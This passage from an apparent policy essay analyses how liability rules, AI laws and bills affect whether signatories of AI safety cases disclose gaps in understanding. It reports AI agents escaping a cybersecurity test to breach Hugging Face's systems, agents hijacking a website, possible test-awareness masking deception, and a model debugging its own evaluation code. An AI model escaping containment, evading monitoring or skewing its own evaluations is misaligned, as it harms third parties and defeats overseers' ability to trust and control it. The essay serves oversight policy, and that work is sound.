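The duty to investigate has to be limited, because the director could always have run one more test. It could cover anomalies that her engineers reported and standard audits that she declined. Suppose an audit costs her 0.05 units and has an even chance of revealing a gap. If we ignore the small risk that remains when it finds nothing, her expected loss from looking is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.31, or about 0.21, roughly half the 0.41 she would face for not looking.

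### Why silence is hard to interpret

A reader of a safety case that mentions no gap in the scoring code cannot tell whether the director looked and found nothing, hid what she found, or never looked. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar problem in financial markets. In his model, managers may have information, such as an earnings forecast, that would change the company's share price if released. As Schaefer (2022) describes it, a manager who has information can truthfully disclose it or withhold it, but a manager who has none cannot prove that she has none.

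If investors knew that every manager had a forecast, hardly any manager could benefit from silence. Investors would assume that a silent company was below average, so managers with only slightly disappointing forecasts would publish them to avoid being grouped with the worst. The average for the remaining silent companies would fall, more managers would publish, and so on until only those with the worst forecasts had nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and it stops if some managers have no forecast.

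Suppose companies are equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $90 million, and three-quarters of managers know their own company's value. Managers who know it is below $30 million stay silent. They make up a third of the informed managers, or a quarter of all managers, and their companies are worth $15 million on average. Another quarter of managers are silent because they don't know their company's value, and their companies are worth $45 million on average. Investors cannot tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average of $30 million for any company whose manager is silent. A manager whose company is worth $10 million therefore gains $20 million by staying silent.

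If nine-tenths of managers knew their company's value, investors would be more suspicious of silence, and only managers whose companies were worth less than about $22 million would choose it. A duty to investigate might have a similar effect on safety cases. Fewer signatories could plausibly claim ignorance, so a regulator would have more reason to question a case that listed no gaps. A list of the audits the company ran and declined would also help by letting an honest director show that she had looked. Managers in Dye's model have no such way to prove their ignorance.

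In Dye's model, chance also determines whether managers are informed, whereas the director can choose whether to find out. If silence benefits her, she has a reason to stay uninformed.

Raising the damages for withholding information can lead to less disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds this in a model of a seller who must compensate the buyer if someone discovers that he withheld bad news. Buyers who expect more compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller is silent, and the higher price makes silence more tempting. Dye assumes that the expected compensation is less than the amount the buyer overpaid.

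This applies only loosely to a signatory. Hospitals might be more willing to buy an AI system with a vague safety case if they could recover their losses from a developer that had misled them. But a fine the director pays to the state does not compensate customers, so it gives them no reason to pay more.

Schaefer adds the possibility of leaks. This makes bad news harder to hide, but it also makes investors more confident in a company when nothing has leaked, so informed managers have more reason to stay silent and hope the news stays hidden. Similarly, protecting whistleblowers makes it more likely that a hidden gap will come out, but a regulator might then trust a company too much because nobody has complained.

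### What disclosure prevents

The illustrative model fixes the chance of harm at 2% whatever the director does, which leaves out the main reason for wanting her to disclose. Suppose the person approving the release reads about the gap and restricts the AI system, which halves the chance of harm. If an accident would do 10,000 units of harm to other people, disclosure spares them 100 units on average. The director saves only 0.05 units in expected sanctions. She might disclose for the sake of those people, and many signatories would, but she has little personal incentive to.

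The model also leaves out her attitude to risk. Without the safe harbour, caution would give her no reason to disclose, because the honest choice brings a certain delay and is also the most likely to end her career. Her chance of a sanction is 1% if she discloses the gap, 0.24% if she hides it and 0.1% if she does not look for one.

A signatory will probably sign more than one safety case. If she hides a gap in each of 10 releases, and each gap has an independent 20% chance of being discovered, there is an 89% chance that somebody discovers at least one. Long careers may therefore encourage more honesty than a calculation about a single release suggests.

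### Do jurors punish people who gave a warning?

The assumption that most needs testing is that disclosure makes the director more likely to be sanctioned after harm. American executives who had reported weak controls before a restatement tended to fare worse, but an experiment is a fairer test because different people can be shown the same accident, some with a prior warning and some without.

Researchers have run such experiments on critical audit matters, which relate to important parts of the accounts and required especially difficult or subjective judgement from the auditor. American auditors have had to disclose these matters in their reports since 2019, starting with the largest companies. Such a disclosure resembles a signatory admitting a gap while still approving the system. Audit firms feared that jurors would treat it as evidence that the auditor had foreseen the problem.

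Gold and Heilmann's *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)* (2019) reviewed six experiments on auditors' liability, with conflicting results. Kelsey Brasel and colleagues (2016) told 528 people recruited online about an auditor who had missed an error. Participants were less likely to hold the auditor liable if he had disclosed a critical audit matter, but only if the error would otherwise have been hard to foresee. In another experiment, 70 lawyers, 50 financial analysts and 150 business students held the auditor less responsible if the error was in the area he had flagged. *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (University of Texas at Austin, 2016) suggests that such a warning can act as an implied disclaimer.

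Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016) found the opposite in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision*. They argue that jurors are lenient towards an auditor who approves accounts that comply with a precise accounting rule, because the rule seems to have left him little choice. Disclosing a critical audit matter weakens that impression by drawing attention to his judgement. In their experiment with 234 students, disclosing one increased the auditor's liability even if it had nothing to do with the error. The increase was smaller if the rule was imprecise, presumably because the participants already thought the auditor had a choice.

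Of the other experiments in the review, one found no significant effect and another found that disclosure made the auditor seem more negligent. In the latter, explaining that an audit provides only "reasonable assurance" reduced the harm to the auditor. A safety case could easily include a similar explanation.

AI developers have few precise rules to follow, so Gimbar and colleagues' results suggest that disclosure might increase the director's liability only modestly. Brasel and colleagues' results suggest that disclosure might even reduce her liability if the danger would have been hard to foresee, which seems true of the unexplained files. But a warning may help an auditor because investors could have read it and decided not to buy the shares. Someone injured by an AI system has probably never seen the safety case and did not accept the risk, so a jury may be less sympathetic to the argument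 that the director gave a warning.

A director who lists the files this year may also find it risky to remove them next year, even if her engineers think they have solved the problem. In *Juror Perceptions of Auditor Liability after a Critical Audit Matter is Removed*, 336 people eligible for jury service were more likely to find an auditor negligent if he had dropped a matter from his report than if he had kept it. If she removed the files, the director would need to explain what her engineers found.

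Evidence that the auditor acted on the problem can reduce blame, at least in some experiments. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* describes research on companies that might go out of business. People were less likely to blame the auditor if he had disclosed a relevant critical audit matter, because they believed he had taken the necessary steps to address the risk.

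These experiments mostly compare an auditor who discloses a matter with one whose report omits it. The participants do not learn that the silent auditor knew about the problem and hid it, so the experiments provide little evidence about a director whose deleted paragraph turns up in her emails. Even if Brasel's result applied fully to the director and cut her chance of a sanction after harm to 5%, disclosing would still leave her with a loss of 0.31 under the original rules, far more than either form of silence, because a sympathetic jury would not compensate her for the delay.

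### Whether records protect the developer

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that AI developers can reduce their legal exposure by thoroughly documenting their safety work. American courts judge negligence by whether a party took reasonable care, which may require more than the industry usually does. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat unsafe because it lacked a working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. A developer could use voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework, to show that it took reasonable care.

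They support this with nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records of how a company manages risk could substantially reduce its liability and make insurance easier to obtain. This is relevant expert opinion, but it does not measure what happened to companies after accidents. It also concerns records of good management, which are easier to defend than an admission that nobody understands something.

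The claim is most convincing for developers who have acted on the gaps they admit. A record showing that two engineers spent three weeks investigating the files, and that the director restricted the release while they continued, will help her show that she took care, but a record showing only that she knew about the files will help the people suing her. Kierans and colleagues themselves think that many AI companies may already be failing in their duty of care because they seem to have no plan for halting development of an unacceptably dangerous system. Documenting the missing plan would not reduce such a company's legal exposure unless it then wrote one.

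They also write mainly about companies. Thorough records might lower the developer's insurance premiums and help it win a lawsuit, while making it easier for a prosecutor to show what the director knew when she signed.

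## How AI laws and bills treat signatories and disclosed gaps

To use those records, a prosecutor would first need an offence to charge the director with. The frontier AI laws adopted by California, New York and the European Union impose duties and fines on companies, and none makes the person who approves a risk assessment liable for it. Chinese cybersecurity law also fines managers directly responsible for a breach, but it punishes failures of network security, not a mistaken judgement that a model is safe.

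More general laws still apply to her. Under one American statute, anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies to a federal agency about a material fact can go to prison for up to five years. If the director sent the Commerce Department a safety case containing a claim she knew was false, prosecutors would not need a new AI law to charge her. The statute also covers concealing a material fact, but courts usually require a legal duty to disclose it. An AI law that required her to list every known gap would create that duty, even if it set no penalties for individuals.

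### Who approves a frontier model

Developers' own policies say who decides, though they change often. Under the versions in force in 2025:

- OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designated, decided whether to release a model and accepted any remaining risk, after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The board could reverse the decision.
- Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together.
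- Google DeepMind left the decision to internal governance bodies. If a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, they had to find its safety case adequate before general release.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had something close to a signatory, while Google DeepMind relied on committees. Haddon-Cave blamed the use of committees at the Ministry of Defence for blurring accountability there. An executive who broke one of these AI companies' policies would be accountable mainly to the company that wrote it.

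President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside auditors, but the executives who signed it were not vouching for any particular model. In *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November, Tam counts the accord among the administration's voluntary safeguards. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

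An AI executive may first become personally liable for a description of AI risk by signing a share prospectus. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November, according to a photograph caption in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. When a company sells shares to the American public, its chief executive, its finance chief and most of its directors must sign a registration statement. Investors can sue each of them if the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. Signatories other than the company have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what they signed.

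This rule gives signatories a reason to investigate, because a signatory who never investigated cannot use the defence. An AI law could apply the same rule to safety cases. But the existing rule protects only investors, and only against losses on their shares, so the prospectus has to mention the unexplained files only if a reasonable investor would care about them.

### California's perjury clause

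Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to have an executive certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying with the bill. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison, but only if the signer knows the statement is false.

Venture capital firms and start-up founders complained that developers could go to prison for failing to predict how others would misuse a model. Wiener replied that an honest mistake is not perjury. He was right about the law, but the distinction may not reassure a founder who has to sign under threat of prison.

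The certificate also had to include an assessment of the risk that the company's safety measures would prove insufficient. That would have been the natural place for the director to list the unexplained files, and a truthful entry could not have been perjury. Declining the audit of the scoring code would not have been perjury either, as long as she didn't claim to have done the audit.

For a time the bill also had a narrow safe harbour. A developer could claim an exemption if it reasonably concluded that its model would lack hazardous capabilities. A developer that made this error in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements. This resembles the American safe harbour for carmakers, except that the developer had to take its product out of service to use it.

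Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024, after criticism from Anthropic and others. The version the legislature passed still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement describing how they had verified compliance and which materials they had reviewed. That requirement might have done more good than the threat of perjury, because an officer who had read only a slide deck would have had to say so or lie. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

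### The laws that passed

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require an officer's certificate. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

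The company is legally safer if the director lists the files accurately than if it publishes a confident report that omits them. The law puts less pressure on her to look for such files in the first place, because a company that has never audited its scoring code can leave the code out of its report unless the omission makes the rest misleading.

SB 53 can even discourage a developer from promising to investigate anomalies, because the developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. A developer that commits to investigating every anomaly within 30 days breaches its framework if an investigation takes 31, whereas one that commits to investigating "as appropriate" hardly ever does. A careful developer that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to write a vague framework, even if it intends to investigate every anomaly promptly.

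The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised money in 2026 at a $900 billion valuation, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Relative to that valuation, the maximum fine is like fining someone with $1 million in savings about $1.10. Damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, borrows heavily from California's SB 53. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the act's text with wording from SB 53. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a false statement or a missing report, and up to $3 million for later ones. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

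Most gaps in understanding are not incidents, so these deadlines do not cover them. An event such as a loss of control generally has to cause actual harm to count as an incident under the two state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The laws also count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls. If the director's engineers discovered that the files were a way of evading monitoring, the company might have to report this within days. No deadline applies while nobody knows what the files are for, so the company can avoid a duty to report by not investigating.

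Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. According to Tam, the state will require annual independent audits from 2028, but these audits will check compliance. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework may have no reason to open the scoring code if the framework doesn't mention it.

### A code whose signatories are companies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses "signatory" to mean a company that has agreed to follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but it is the main way for developers to show that they comply with the mandatory safety duties in the EU's AI Act.

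The code requires companies to disclose more about their doubts than the American laws do. Before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, a company must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable, under what conditions that justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. Having to describe those conditions comes close to having to disclose defeaters. The company must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, which gives it some duty to look for gaps nobody has noticed.

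Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Answering a Commission request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is also a breach. Because negligence is enough, a company cannot excuse itself by saying it never examined a reported anomaly.

Listing a gap still has a drawback for the company, because the code tells companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. If the director admits that nobody can explain the files, the company may need stronger safeguards or a later release. Since the company pays the fines, it may also be tempted to blame her for them. The code forbids retaliation against workers who share concerns about systemic risk with the authorities, but it is less clear that this protects an executive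 whose own approval is in question.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. Its two-year term ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce unfinished bills.

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will, in certain kinds of incident, materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. Mitigation is acceptable if it makes the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

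Both definitions handle gaps in understanding badly. Until someone connects the unexplained files to a possible disaster, the company can argue that no disaster is foreseeable. Nobody can weigh the model's benefits against a risk of unknown size. The director could honestly report the files and still be unable to say whether the model meets the standard.

The bill would make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers, and it would treat them more favourably than the director. A verifier must lose its licence if models it approved fail to meet the standard, unless it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the model failed only because the developer ignored the advice. This combines outcome liability with a safe harbour for disclosed gaps. The verifier also has a reason to look for weaknesses, because the safe harbour covers only those it finds.

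The requirement for an adequate remedy is sensible, because otherwise a verifier could protect itself by listing many doubts. For a behaviour that nobody understands, the only adequate remedy may be to restrict or delay the model, and the developer that pays the verifier will not want to be told that. According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, people harmed by a model could sue the verifier only if its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. The main risk to a careless verifier would therefore be losing its licence.

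A similar clause would suit the director. If she listed the files and recommended restricting the model, but the chief executive overruled her, responsibility would pass to him. The clause would work like the written referrals British duty holders send to their superiors.

The July bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). A developer that failed to publish a required report for 100 days could owe up to $100 million. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that defying a government order to suspend development could also bring criminal penalties. Those criminal penalties would not apply to a mistaken approval.

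Developers could redact published reports to protect trade secrets, security and "risk-prevention mechanisms". PolicyRisk says they would still give the regulator unredacted copies, and that assessment reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Danish aviation needed similar confidentiality to get incident reports coming in again. However, outside researchers might never hear of unexplained behaviour that they might recognise from their own work.

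Trahan released a summary of a revised version in November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the revision would let states keep stricter laws, many of which the original would have blocked. Hashim and colleagues say that the new bill sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte is not formally on it.

#### Approval before release

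Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verifiers. The approval requirement makes an awkward admission riskier, because the company could lose months of sales if the regulator reads it and refuses approval. But the director would no longer carry the release decision alone, since the regulator would also have to agree. Whether she would be more candid depends on how the regulator treats the first few companies that admit something strange.

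Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act would also include civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

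The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that means liability regardless of care, it resembles the proposal to make the company pay so that individuals can speak freely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has also written a model strict-liability bill. Under either bill, listing the files would add little to what the company owed, and any pressure the bill put on the director to run the audit would reach her only through her employer.

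Under the SAFE draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" in developing models. The Center might use this power to insist that a named engineer be able to explain the AI-written code that grades a model's answers. But most of the Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 even if it became law in January 2027.

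#### Executives who certify, and what they have reason to know

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework for AI charters, which is not yet a bill, would come closest to creating a personally liable safety-case signatory. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board.

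The director risks a perjury charge if she hides what she knows, and the duty to identify risks gives her company a reason to look for them. Signing every quarter would also let her correct an omission within three months. But she would repeat the same claims four times a year, and people tend to defend claims they have committed themselves to. Requiring her to state in each certificate what had changed since the last one might help.

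The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, uses the phrase "knew, or had reason to know". American lawyers often distinguish "reason to know" from "should have known". Someone has reason to know a fact if a sensible person would infer it from the information she already has, and should have known it if reasonable care would have led her to find out. On that reading, the engineer's remark might give the director reason to know that the model behaves differently in safety tests. It would not give her reason to know of a fault in the scoring code, so declining the audit would remain the safer choice. Courts do not always observe the distinction, and Congress could avoid the problem by adding "should have known".

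#### A safe harbour for published failures

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, comes closest to a general safe harbour for disclosed gaps, though it covers only AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. Developers would be immune from many civil claims if they published their model's specifications, known limitations and failure modes. They could lose that immunity for harm from a newly discovered failure they did not document within 30 days. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud.

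The bill makes it safer to publish a known problem, as just-culture supporters would want. But the 30-day period begins when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that doesn't test for failures would have nothing to publish and could keep its immunity unless a court found it reckless. The bill would also leave an injured client without a claim against the developer, even if only an engineer could understand the warning.

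The table gives a rough judgement of how each measure would change the legal position of the developer or signatory.

| Law or bill | Who is liable | Main trigger | Listing a known gap | Looking for more | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | Developer, and the certifying officer for perjury | Breach, or a knowingly false certificate | Safer | Little change | Vetoed in a later form |
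| SB 53 | Large developers | Misleading statement, missing report or breach of own framework | Slightly safer | Riskier if it turns a gap into a reportable incident | In force |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | False statement or missing report | Slightly safer | Much as in SB 53 | Effective January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Companies | Intentional or negligent breach | Safer, but may require more safeguards | Safer | In force |
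| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers; verifiers can lose their licences | Breach, or failure of a verified model | Safer for verifiers | Safer for verifiers | Revised version proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Developers | Release without approval | May delay approval | Depends on the verifiers | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Breach, or unintended harm to others | Little change in liability, but may delay release | Safer if the company pays for all harm | Discussion draft |
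| Jayapal's charters | Executives and companies | Knowingly false certificate, or failure to identify risks | Safer | Safer for the company | Framework only |
| RISE Act | Developers | Harm outside the immunity | Safer | Riskier unless it publishes what it finds | Introduced in 2025 |

### What developers already admit

Developers have disclosed some striking gaps in their understanding without any threat of personal liability. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report released with the model in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained why the model deceived people so rarely in Apollo's tests.

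In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed a problem similar to hers with the scoring code. It had used the model to debug the software that evaluated the model, partly because time was short. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own measurements this way.

*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much harder to monitor than earlier models and left some employees "deeply concerned". A monitoring gap like this undermines other parts of a safety case, because a developer must be able to monitor the model to argue that "we would notice if the model misbehaved".

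These admissions are weak evidence that a no-blame approach already works and that personal liability would undermine it. The companies lost fairly little by making them, since they released the models anyway. They would also have gained little by staying silent, because outside researchers who used the models might have discovered the test awareness themselves. Nobody outside the companies can count the gaps they did not disclose.

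The admissions show that a developer can list a serious gap and explain why it went ahead anyway. If a new law made executives sign such documents, researchers could easily check whether system cards became vaguer by counting the entries that give a specific observation and a frequency before and after the law.

### What came out quickly and what came out late

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show the difference that outside discovery can make. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

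The other incident took longer to come out. In May, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. Irwin quotes a Reuters report from September that OpenAI officials "learned of the incident weeks ago but kept it under wraps". The public apparently knew nothing about it until journalists found out, whereas in the first incident the victim had already raised the alarm.

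OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait, such as finishing an investigation or protecting the website's owner, and two cases prove little. Both cases also involved events that left traces on other people's computers, which may not be true of the director's unexplained files.

OpenAI faced political consequences despite the quicker disclosure. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days later, and Axios reported in September that Hawley had opened a Senate inquiry into the breach. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and investigators would probably have traced it to OpenAI anyway, so other companies would be going too far if they concluded from this case that admitting an incident leads to investigations.

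The Kill Switch Act would require developers to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but it excludes those during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This encourages companies to test for bad behaviour, because they can provoke it in a test without having to report it. The exclusion might also have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. A better exclusion would stop applying when a model affects someone outside the test.

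### Finding a gap that nobody has listed

If the director omits the files, someone with access to the company's logs has to find them. The SAFE draft would give that access to government evaluators. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access".

An evaluator who works on site can ask engineers what worries them and compare their answers with the safety case. That raises the chance of discovering an omission, which matters more to the director than the size of the fine. The evaluator can also commission the audit the director declined. If someone else will examine the scoring code anyway, the director gains little by not knowing what it contains, and she would probably rather find the problem first.

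American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s and limit how long each can stay at one site, partly to preserve the inspectors' independence. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, because they may come to see the company's difficulties from its point of view or hope for a job there. Engineers might also become careful about what they put in writing once an outsider can read their messages. If AI systems wrote the scoring code, an evaluator may understand it no better than the engineers do.

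Visiting auditors see less. Under the July FRONTIER Act, large developers would hire a third party each year to check that they were following their own frameworks. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, but the developer would choose and pay the auditor. If the framework required the director to record anomalies, the auditor could catch her deleting a known one, because the safety case would not match the test logs. An auditor would have little to check if the framework were vague.

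Employees know most about what their company has left out, but they can lose their jobs for saying so. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that OpenAI fired three people in October, one of whom believed it was "for prioritizing safety". That is only one side of a dispute, but it may deter colleagues from raising concerns before they hear the other side.

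California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or break the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who works on training and happens to notice the model's caution might not qualify, but general whistleblower laws would still cover him if he reported a breach.

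Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend whistleblower protection nationwide. Tech Policy Press' *Congress can get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try* praises the bill for covering any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law, because many serious AI risks are still legal.

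Requiring a danger to be "specific" and "substantial" makes it hard to protect people who report gaps in understanding. An engineer who says "the model makes files and we don't know why" cannot specify a danger or show that it is substantial. He may have to investigate further to qualify for protection, and the director could refuse to let him. A law could also protect an employee who reports that a safety case omits a known, unexplained behaviour. He could prove the omission by showing that the behaviour appears in the test log but not in the safety case, without having to know whether the files are dangerous.
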